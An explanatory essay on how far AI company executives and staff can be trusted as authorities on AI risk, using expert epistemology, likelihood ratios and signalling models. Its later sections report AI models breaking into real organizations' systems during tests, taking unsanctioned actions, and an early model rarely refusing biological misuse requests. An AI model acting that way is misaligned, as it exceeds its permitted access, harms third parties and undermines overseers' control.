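# AI company leaders and staff as authorities on AI risk

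## What insiders claim and what would make them experts

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their current executives and employees, called insiders here, have become some of the most prominent voices on whether AI is dangerous. They know things about the models that outsiders cannot. But they also build the models for a living, and many own shares in the companies, so anyone who wants to learn from their warnings has to work out how far to believe them.

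On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a small American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that drew wide notice. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. CIO Dive found no signatory from Amazon or its partner Hugging Face. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, so there is no real doubt that these executives endorsed the sentence. It is less clear what they were endorsing, because the sentence contains no probability, date or proposed measure.

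Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that same day, Goudarzi (2023) asked why people would go on releasing and improving something they fear this much, when AI, unlike a tsunami, is made by people. Goudarzi quoted Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, who dismissed the warning as a way to distract the public from what the companies were already doing, such as taking data and burning energy. A more charitable answer is that an executive could sincerely sign the warning and still keep building AI because they expect rivals to build it regardless, and a signature alone doesn't show which answer is right.

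### Four kinds of claim

Insiders make very different kinds of claims about AI risk, and someone well placed to make one kind may be badly placed to make another.

Some claims concern plain facts about unreleased systems. In July 2025 Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an unreleased experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Wei spoke more or less as an eyewitness. A juror who knows nothing about a crime can assess an eyewitness by finding out whether the witness was there and has good eyesight. Likewise, an outsider can ask whether the speaker worked on the model and saw the test. Insiders have this privileged access to unreleased models, internal results, incidents and discussions almost by definition.

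Other claims concern what a company does and believes. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly backed Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes Hubinger as saying "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and also reports the claim that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. Hubinger is about as good a witness as exists on whether there is a plan, since it would presumably come from the Alignment Science team. The claim about what "we" believe is weaker, because Hubinger can speak personally, and probably for close colleagues, but Anthropic has thousands of employees.

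Insiders also forecast how likely a disaster is. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. A year earlier, Amodei had told Axios that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". These are forecasts of different events, though people tend to quote such figures side by side. Hubinger's is for extinction by a deadline, while Amodei's is for an unspecified disaster with no deadline. Axios adds that inside a lab a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, it isn't calculated from past cases, as an insurer's accident rate is.

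The last kind of claim is policy advice. The 2023 statement is an example, because it tells governments what their priorities should be. Even if Boeing's head of safety knew exactly how often a certain aircraft would crash, that knowledge wouldn't settle whether passengers should accept the risk. Similarly, someone could accept Hubinger's 10% as exactly right and still need to know whether a given law would work, how other countries would respond, and how much present benefit people are willing to give up for safety. Working on language models teaches very little about any of this.

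In the same week, Hubinger reported a fact about Anthropic and estimated the probability of human extinction. Readers can easily give the estimate the trust that the fact deserves. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann, in the essay *Experts*, treats it as uncontroversial that expertise is always confined to some domain. He observes that mathematicians have helped biology and economics make great progress without being experts in either field.

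### Reputation and the real thing

The standard starting point for deciding whether an insider is an expert is *Experts*, a 2001 paper by the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, which separates two senses of the word. A person has *reputational expertise* if others widely regard them as an expert, whether or not they are one. A person has *objective expertise* if they hold more true beliefs, or fewer false ones, about the subject than the vast majority of people do. Since most people may know very little about the subject, Goldman also requires an expert to have a substantial body of true beliefs about it. The expert must also have the skill to use that knowledge on new questions.

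Later writers have found fault with the details. Someone who suspends judgement about everything has very few false beliefs but is not an expert. Grundmann therefore proposes that an expert has more evidence about the domain than most people, reasons from it more reliably, and is competent enough in absolute terms as a result. This version fits insiders rather well because it shows where their expertise is in doubt. Privileged access gives them more evidence, and many of them are plainly better than most people at reasoning about how models work. Neither a job title nor a famous signature settles whether that makes them competent about *catastrophe*.

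A rival approach defines experts by what they contribute. Michel Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* contrasts novice-oriented accounts, which define an expert as someone able to help laypeople with their questions, with research-oriented accounts, which define an expert as someone able to advance the field. Croce defends the research-oriented view. On that view, a company researcher who makes discoveries about how models behave is an expert on model behaviour, even if they can't explain those discoveries to a journalist. A chief executive who explains AI clearly but could no longer do the research would be what Croce calls an epistemic authority, a person who knows more than the listener and can pass it on. Croce's example is a grandmother who tells her grandson how fish breathe. Several of the insiders with the largest audiences may be closer to epistemic authorities than their reputations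 suggest, although some executives, including Hassabis and Amodei, came up through research.

None of this settles whether anyone can yet be an expert on an event that has never happened. Grundmann argues that Ptolemy was an expert astronomer by the standards of his time, even though he believed that the sun goes round the earth. Franz Gall, who read personality from the shape of the skull, was never an expert, because skulls don't contain that information and so nobody could be competent at reading it from them. It is unclear whether forecasting an AI catastrophe is more like early astronomy or phrenology.

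People can be experts on an event that has never happened. The first engineers to land a spacecraft on the moon had no precedent, and Goldman counts that feat among the things that rightly persuade outsiders that someone has special knowledge. But the engineers had a theory of motion that people had tested for centuries on everything from cannonballs to planets. No theory with that kind of record covers AI systems more capable than their makers. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has now joined its board, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment. He may be right, but his forecast rests on argument and on extrapolation from weaker systems, and a well-informed colleague can look at the same evidence and disagree.

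Goldman also allows for a weaker sense of "expert", a person who thoroughly knows the evidence and the competing arguments but may be wrong about the main question. Many insiders are experts on extinction in this sense, and so are some academics who have never worked at a company. Insiders can meet the stronger standard on narrower questions that feed into the forecast, such as whether a model deceives its testers or how fast it is improving, because the answers eventually become known. On extinction, probably nobody can currently demonstrate more than the weaker kind of expertise.

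### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Most people who hear these claims are what Goldman calls novices. Novices have no opinions on the subject, or no confidence in the ones they have, so they can't evaluate experts by comparing the experts' statements with their own views. When two apparent experts contradict each other, a novice has to judge the speakers. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for this: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts (which include credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

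Arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning the novice cannot check whether they are true. The novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one side keeps answering the other's points while its own go unanswered, Goldman treats this as inconclusive evidence that it knows more. Grundmann gives this evidence hardly any weight because a quack can perform just as well. Grundmann's doubt seems the safer guide for judging company executives, who speak in public constantly and get good at it.

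Agreement is where the 2023 statement looks strongest, with more than 350 signatures by Goudarzi's count. Goldman shows with a little probability theory why the count can mislead. Say that expert X believes some hypothesis H. How far this should move a listener depends on how much likelier X is to believe H if it is true than if it is false. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the listener should multiply that ratio by another:

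P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y agrees with X just as often when H is false as when it is true, the second ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. Suppose, for example, that X is three times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time in either case, the combined ratio stays at three, but if Y agrees 80% of the time when H is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the ratio doubles to six.

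Insiders share much of their evidence and many of their influences. They read the same internal reports and move between the same few companies (Coxon worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, and so did Amodei). Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones, but they can still add some. Goldman points out that a person who hears someone else's reasons, tries hard to refute them and fails does provide extra evidence. But a list of names doesn't show which signatories did that, or how many people read the sentence and declined to sign.

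Credentials raise the problem of domains again. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10–20%, has a Nobel Prize, one of the strongest endorsements scientists can give. But he received it for work on neural networks, and no comparable body certifies people who forecast catastrophes. Grundmann also warns that credentials mostly reflect past competence, and cites Peter Duesberg, an eminent virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Grundmann thinks laypeople are better guided by broad agreement within a scientific community that is open, competitive and reasonably free of outside motives. Unpublished research inside a company has not been through that process.

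Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of who is an expert, because a novice can use them without becoming one. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to check an astronomer's prediction by looking up. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right evidently has expertise.

Forecasts of extinction can't build up a record in this way. Nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened, and survival does little to show which forecaster was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 1%, and a listener starts out trusting them equally. If humanity survives the ten years, the listener's confidence in the second forecaster should rise only from 50% to about 52%, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and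 the second 99%. Novices can, however, check how the same people did on questions that resolve sooner.

### What insiders stand to gain or lose

That leaves interests and biases. A speaker has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose by what their listeners believe, whether or not the prospect sways them, so pointing out the conflict doesn't accuse them of lying. Goldman stresses that interests can distort sincere opinions too, and gives an example from medicine. Among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. These figures don't show why the results differ (companies might simply choose to sponsor studies of better drugs), but readers of such studies should still consider who paid for them. A bias shared by a whole research community is even harder to spot,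 because its members will vouch for one another. Goldman mentions fields that habitually overstate their findings to attract funding.

AI insiders now have very large sums at stake. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, and raised $81.3 billion. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) put the company's value at $1.27 trillion at the first day's close. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put it at $1.6 trillion by the end of the first week. Employees held about 1.8 billion stock options at an average price of $2.91, plus other equity equivalent to more than 1.1 billion shares. Cameron valued these holdings at over $270 billion at the first day's closing price. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gave a lower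 total of $232 billion, roughly what the same holdings were worth at the offer price.

The company had around 5,300 employees at the end of September. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 of them hold more than $10 million each, about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each, and each of the seven founders has over $20 billion. A 10% change in the share price would change the value of a $10 million holding by $1 million.

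How much this constrains a person depends on what they are free to sell. Technology companies normally grant equity that vests, so employees earn it over several years and forfeit the unvested part if they leave. Many companies also bar insiders from selling for some months after a listing. IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employee millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell a limited portion from the first day. Money that an employee has already taken out no longer depends on what the public thinks of AI, but the value of their remaining equity does. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh shareholders' interests against its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) explains. That duty falls on the company and doesn't remove the employee's financial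 interest, because their shares are still worth whatever the market will pay.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage, having disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the company had made no final decision on timing, and CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation as $852 billion. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to care what investors believe, so its insiders have a conflict of interest well before trading begins. Google DeepMind's staff work for Alphabet, which has traded publicly for two decades and earns most of its money from advertising, so their wealth probably depends less on beliefs about AI.

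Regulation is the other large stake. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, though the proposal has not become law. Gerry Tsoukalas, who teaches AI and management at Oxford, told Cameron that Anthropic's future could depend on how the midterm elections affect AI regulation. An Anthropic employee whose warnings helped pass a superintelligence ban would very likely make their own shares less valuable, but the shares might go up if the warnings mainly convinced customers that Claude was extraordinarily powerful.

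## How far a statement from an interested speaker should move a listener

A listener would be wrong to ignore an insider's warning, whatever the insider's interests. How much it should change the listener's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the insider would give the warning if the danger were real, divided by the probability that they would give it if it were not. Goldman applies the same comparison to experts who agree. A conflict of interest can lower or raise the ratio.

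### One warning from three speakers

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and could hear about it from any of three people. An academic has nothing to gain either way. A consultant sells protection against dangerous AI, and so benefits if people are alarmed. An executive benefits if people think the system is safe, because otherwise the executive would have to withdraw it from sale. The numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

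| Speaker | Warns if the system is dangerous | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 80% | 10% | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| Consultant | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Executive | 30% | 2% | 15 | 63% | 7% |

A reader can check the last two columns most easily by imagining 1,000 such systems, of which 100 are dangerous. The academic warns about 80 of the dangerous systems and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so 80 of the 170 warnings, or 47%, are right. The consultant warns about 90 dangerous systems and 540 harmless ones, so 14% of those warnings are right. The executive warns about only 30 dangerous systems and 18 harmless ones, so 63% of those warnings are right.

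The consultant's conflict of interest makes the warning much weaker evidence, but the listener should still raise their estimate of the probability that the system is dangerous from 10% to 14%. The warning would be no evidence only if the consultant gave it equally often whether or not the system was dangerous. The executive's conflict of interest makes the executive's warning stronger evidence than the academic's, because it is a statement against interest, meaning that the speaker would lose something if listeners believed it.

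The executive's warnings carry weight because they are hardly ever false. The executive still isn't a better source overall, since they keep quiet about 70 of the 100 dangerous systems. If they warned about 10% of harmless systems instead of 2%, the ratio would drop from 15 to 3, and a warning would raise the listener's estimate only to 25%. So before giving a statement against interest extra credit, a listener needs to ask whether the speaker had another reason to make it, such as a belief that talk of danger would impress customers.

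Silence should move the listener more when it comes from the consultant than when it comes from the executive, the reverse of the result for warnings. The consultant stays silent about 10 dangerous systems and 360 harmless ones, which should bring the listener's estimate down from 10% to about 3%, almost as low as the academic's silence would. The executive stays silent about 952 of the 1,000 systems, 70 of them dangerous, which should bring the estimate down only to 7%. An executive's silence is weak reassurance because the listener would expect it in nearly every case.

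### Cheap talk

The table's figures for how often each person warns are assumptions. Economists have tried to work out what a self-interested speaker would say to a listener who knows about the bias and allows for it. The standard answer comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which models cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can check.

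In the simplest version, the danger is a number θ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the speaker knows θ. The speaker sends a message, and the listener then chooses a level of precaution, a. The listener wants precaution to match the danger and loses (a − θ)² if it doesn't. The speaker wants somewhat more precaution and loses (a − θ − b)², where b is the speaker's bias. Both sides know b.

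In this model, the consultant won't keep reporting exact figures honestly. If b is 0.05 and the listener takes every figure at face value, a consultant who sees a danger of 0.50 will report 0.55. If the listener learns to subtract 0.05, the consultant will report 0.60, and so on without end. The consultant can still report rough categories honestly, because exaggerating by a whole category would produce more precaution than even the consultant wants.

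The size of the categories follows from what happens at the boundary between two of them. A listener who hears only a category will choose its midpoint. A speaker whose θ falls exactly on a boundary must find the two neighbouring midpoints equally good, or the boundary would shift. That requires the speaker's ideal, θ + b, to lie halfway between them, and a little algebra shows that each category must then be 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N categories and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to

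Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since w must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the consultant can convey at most three, which we can label "low", "medium" and "high". The cut-offs fall at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the listener responds with precautions of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A consultant who sees a danger of 0.40 wants precaution of 0.45. Saying "medium" produces a precaution 0.15 too low, while saying "high" produces one 0.28 too high, so the consultant truthfully says "medium". Once b reaches 0.25, even two categories are impossible, and the listener learns nothing from the consultant.

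Below that point, a listener who knows the speaker's bias can still learn a lot from the advice. With no advice, the listener's average squared error would be 0.083. Three honest categories cut it by about four-fifths, to 0.016. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) works through two other cases. A bias of 1/40 allows four messages and leaves an error of 0.008, while a bias of 1/9 allows only two and leaves an error of 0.033.

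The categories also differ in width. For a speaker who gains from alarm, "high" covers more than half the scale and "low" only about an eighth, so their reassurances are much more precise than their warnings. The reverse is true for a speaker who gains from calm. This matches the table, where the executive's warning and the consultant's silence carried the most information for speakers with their interests.

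The model doesn't guarantee that any of this information reaches the listener. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. In the version above, this leaves both sides worse off. People who dismiss everything AI executives say as marketing may help cause the empty talk they complain about.

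People also often reveal more than the theory predicts, according to laboratory studies cited in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiments, language models took the speaker's role, and most simply added the bias to the true figure. With the bias, b, set at 0.01, 99.5% of the reports came within 0.002 of the truth plus b. A listener who knows b can correct for this exaggeration by subtracting b from the report.

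A speaker whose general enthusiasm isn't credible can still make credible comparisons. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who wants a buyer to take one of two products and doesn't care which. The buyer can't trust the seller's claim that both are good but can trust advice about which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an insider who gains from alarm about AI in general might be a good guide to whether cyberattacks or biological weapons are the more urgent problem, if the insider's company doesn't make its money from one of them.

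### Acts that cost something

When a speaker's and a listener's interests differ too much for talk to be informative, the listener can look at what the speaker does. A costly signal is an act that a person or firm would be unlikely to take unless they believed what it implies. The economist Michael Spence introduced the idea in 1973 with the example of education. An employer can't see how talented an applicant is, but more talented workers find education less costly (Liu and Pei 2020). A degree can therefore reveal talent even if the course taught nothing, as long as less talented people would not find it worth getting.

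Delaying a release shows that an AI company is worried about its model only if an unworried company would lose money by delaying. Suppose that a delay would cost a company $100 million in sales and earn it goodwill worth $50 million. A company that believes its model is dangerous also expects to avoid $300 million in damage by waiting, so it comes out $250 million ahead. A company that believes its model is safe expects to avoid only $10 million in damage, so it would lose $40 million. Only the worried company delays, and outsiders can infer its belief from the delay. But if the goodwill were worth $150 million, the unworried company would gain $60 million by delaying too, and a delay would reveal nothing about a company's beliefs even though it would still cost $100 million in sales.

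The same goes for individuals. Giving up $1 million in shares is a much weaker signal from a founder with $20 billion than from a recent hire with little else. The signal is also weaker if the person expects the gesture to lead to a book contract or a better job.

### When silence is bad news

When statements can be checked, a listener can learn from what a company leaves out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk, where speakers can lie freely, with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, where speakers can withhold facts but can't misstate them.

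Suppose companies give their models a safety score from 0 to 100, with all scores equally likely, and auditors can confirm any score a company publishes. If listeners at first assume that a silent company has the average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. Listeners will then realize that only scores of 50 or below remain hidden, and assume that a silent company has a score of 25. Now every company above 25 publishes, and so on. In the end, only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so listeners can safely assume that any silent company scored 0.

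That inference is much harsher than the one about the executive, whose silence was mildly good news because it meant the executive had given no warning. The silent company here has failed to offer proof of safety that it could easily have provided.

The argument depends on listeners knowing that the company has a score to publish. If they think there is an even chance that it never ran the test, companies with scores above about 41 will publish and the rest will stay silent. Listeners will treat silence as a score of about 41, because some silent companies scored low and others never ran the test. Outsiders are usually in this position with frontier AI companies, which run many internal tests that outsiders have never heard of. Requiring companies just to list the tests they had run would make their silence more informative.

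*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying without penalty and perfect checkability as two ends of a continuum, and most real statements fall somewhere in between. An executive who misstates an internal test result runs some risk that a colleague will expose it, but one who forecasts extinction runs hardly any such risk.

### Speakers with opposite interests

Hearing from a second biased speaker only sometimes helps. Krishna and Morgan study two experts who both know the truth and advise a decision-maker in turn, the second after hearing the first.

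Krishna and Morgan prove that consulting two experts with the same direction of bias never beats consulting the less biased one alone. Suppose, for example, that both experts gain from alarm and the decision-maker believes whichever figure is lower. An expert who exaggerates alone achieves nothing. But if the first expert to speak exaggerates slightly, the second does better by repeating the exaggeration than by correcting it. The first can foresee this, so the rule does not force honesty.

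If one speaker gains from alarm and the other from calm, whoever speaks second would rather correct the first speaker's exaggeration than join in. Krishna and Morgan find that two such speakers can reveal the exact truth over part of the range of possibilities, even in some cases where each would have revealed nothing alone. They never do so over the whole range, and if both have extreme enough biases, they reveal nothing.

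This result seems to favour public debates between AI executives and their critics only if both speakers know the facts. A critic without privileged access can't tell when an executive is slanting an internal test result. Staff at a rival company would be happy to expose the flaws in a competitor's model, but they haven't seen the unreleased version either. And on whether AI in general is dangerous, they may well share the executive's interest. The model therefore supports giving privileged access to someone whose interests conflict with the company's.

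Asking experts separately can also help. If neither expert knew about the other, the decision-maker could combine their answers and learn more than from either alone, even when both had the same bias. In Krishna and Morgan's example, one expert's answers divide the scale at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the other's divide it at about 0.28, so together they would divide it into five parts instead of four.

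### Colleagues who agree

Listeners can easily overcount warnings from insiders by treating them as independent. Suppose ten employees of one company all have the consultant's incentives, so each one's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the warnings were independent, their combined ratio would be about 58, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 86%. But if the false warnings all came from something the ten share, such as a mistaken internal report or a gloomy company culture, the employees would all warn together, 90% of the time if the system is dangerous and 60% of the time if it isn't. The combined ratio would still be 1.5, and the estimate should rise only to 14%.

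This is Goldman's argument about agreement applied to a group. His extreme case is a guru with blind followers, but the argument also applies to experts who don't follow one another. Goldman notes that two people in the same field often pick up ideas from a third person, even if neither has influenced the other.

The philosopher David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind this argument isn't true in general. He thinks Goldman's formal proof relies on an unjustified assumption, and he offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Jennifer Lackey, who also criticizes the principle, gives a reason why a follower's agreement might add some support. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her reason with a logic exam in which Chad copies an answer from Beth. If Chad first considered whether Beth was good at logic, his decision to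 copy her is evidence that she is, so an outsider should trust the answer a little more.

Barnett accepts Lackey's point about the exam but keeps a version of Goldman's principle, on which the value of agreement depends on whether one could have predicted it. Chad's answer adds nothing if he would have copied Beth no matter what, but it adds something if he checks her work and might catch a mistake. If Beth is right five times out of six, her answer alone deserves 83% confidence. If Chad then checks it with a 50% chance of catching a mistake, his agreement raises that to 91%.

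On this account, people can be dependent even if none of them copies another. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while one person, Dawn, judges it by head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions were always going to agree.

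Coady's objection shows that an AI company's whole staff should not be counted as a single witness. Some employees will have checked the reasoning, and others chose the company because they had compared its views with those of its rivals. Still, Barnett's question suggests discounting their statements heavily. If a company recruits people who are worried about AI, and they all extrapolate from the same internal results, an outsider could have guessed most of what they would say. A warning from an employee known for thinking the danger exaggerated would add much more.

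### Sincere bias and unknown interests

In the cheap talk model, the speaker knows the truth and decides how much of it to reveal. But many insiders probably believe what they say, even if their interests helped shape the belief.

Likelihood ratios still work when the bias is sincere, and the table is the same whether the consultant's false warnings are lies or honest mistakes. But sincere bias sharply limits what a costly signal can prove. Suppose that, because of their company's culture, 90% of employees would come to believe in a danger if it were real, and 60% would believe in it if it weren't. An employee who gives up a fortune over that belief may remove all doubt about whether they hold it. The sacrifice is still only evidence of what the employee thinks, so the likelihood ratio for the danger itself can't rise above 1.5 (90% divided by 60%).

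Sobel and Crawford's listener also knows exactly how biased the speaker is and in which direction, but listeners to AI executives often don't. Suppose someone hears a warning and thinks the speaker is equally likely to have the consultant's interests or the executive's. The answer is then 18%, much closer to the consultant's 14% than to the executive's 63%, because people who gain from alarm give warnings far more often. The warning is therefore evidence about the speaker, and the listener should now be 93% confident that this one gains from alarm.

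Listeners should therefore try to find out what a speaker stands to gain. A listener who discovered that this speaker actually benefits from people staying calm should raise their estimate from 18% to 63%, without learning anything more about the system. However, Chung and Harbaugh caution that openness about an expert's incentives can improve communication without making the advice unbiased.

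## The case for giving insiders special weight

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Senator Sanders said "the very people building this technology" admit it could threaten humanity's future. Sanders was treating the warnings as an admission, which people tend to believe more readily than a bystander's accusation. The case for giving insiders' warnings this extra weight starts with what insiders can see. Its defenders add that many insiders had these fears before they had anything to sell, and that their companies have since suffered for acting on them.

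### How far ahead insiders are

Most people first meet a model on the day of its release. Employees have used it, and watched it fail tests, well before then.

Dates from 2026 give a rough idea of how much earlier employees learn about a model than the public does. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that a coming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the finished model's tests and safeguards, is dated September 3. Employees therefore had worrying results at least 27 days before the public had the model. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It had disclosed the incident by July 30, so Astra was in training at least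 five weeks before release.

Even some outsiders got early access to the later GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its testers, who look for biological risks, got access on October 26, which was 22 days before the public did. OpenAI's own staff presumably had it even earlier. All these figures are minimums, and a lead of one to three months seems a reasonable guess for a model that is eventually released.

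AI companies never release some of their models. One model involved in Anthropic's 2026 security incidents was an internal research model that the company didn't intend for general release. Anthropic describes it as roughly as capable as Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models at the time. The public knows only what Anthropic has chosen to disclose about the internal model.

A lead of a month or two matters more if progress is fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as calling for "extreme caution" about AI building its successors. Outsiders can track when models are released, but only employees can see how much of the research behind those releases AI is doing.

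Insiders can also investigate in much more depth than outsiders. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity to check whether its models had broken into any other real systems, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. To understand the break-ins it already knew about, its researchers restarted models from chosen points in the incidents, changed the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they acted differently. They also examined the models' internal activity. They found that making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its targets were real barely changed its behaviour until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but nobody could have learned this by reading it.

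### Access without a job

All this supports believing people who have looked at the evidence, including some who don't work for the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with some outer safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests in one test of biological misuse. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all the requests.

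Insiders can also miss evidence to which they have privileged access. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigator. For those seven months, its employees knew no more about the incident than outsiders did. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

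So a listener should ask what a particular insider has examined. An Anthropic salesperson who has never opened a transcript knows little more about these incidents than someone who has read the published account. If companies gave outside testers ongoing, employee-like access, as Amodei has promised to do at Anthropic, those testers would have the same advantage as insiders without owning shares in the company.

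### Fears older than the companies

The suspicion that insiders invented their fears to sell AI has trouble with the dates. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, were writing about dangerous machine behaviour five years before Amodei and Chris Olah helped to found Anthropic. Both worked at Google Brain at the time. (Another of the paper's authors, John Schulman, was already at OpenAI.)

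The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design of AI systems. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot's designers reward it only for cleaning quickly, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. The underlying problem is that a machine whose goal covers only one thing is indifferent to everything else.

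Ten years later, Anthropic found a similar fault in its own models. It calls this fault recklessness, meaning that the models keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. The 2016 paper also predicted that such problems would matter more as systems became more autonomous. This deserves some credit under Goldman's test of track records, but not much, because the paper gave no dates or probabilities to score, and it was fairly safe to predict that complicated machines would sometimes pursue their goals in harmful ways.

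The paper is also weaker evidence of an early fear of extinction than people might assume. Amodei and colleagues thought AI was likely to be overwhelmingly beneficial. They wrote that discussing accidents didn't require extreme scenarios about superintelligence, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation. Sam Altman is a better example. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

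Someone who has long believed that AI is dangerous is less likely to be lying when they warn about it. But their latest warning is also less informative, because someone who was already worried in 2015 would probably still be worried now even if the models had turned out fairly safe. Suppose a lifelong worrier would warn about today's models 95% of the time if they were dangerous and 80% of the time if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the warning should raise a listener's estimate of the probability that the models are dangerous from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose a former sceptic would warn 40% of the time if the models were dangerous and 5% of the time if they weren't. The ratio is then 8, and the warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 47%.

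Changes of mind therefore deserve more attention than long records of concern. Amodei says that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 but is now necessary. That change is more informative than his concern about cleaning robots in 2016, though he also has more at stake now.

### Anthropic reports on itself

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis.

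The disclosure was obviously bad for Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful company and was preparing to list its shares. The company was telling customers, regulators and possible investors that its products had attacked strangers, some of whom might sue.

Anthropic's disclosure has other explanations, however. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so it wasn't the first to face the embarrassment. It also notified the affected organizations, any of which could have made the incidents public. A model that can break into real companies is also evidently powerful, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked in its headline whether the announcement was real worry or marketing.

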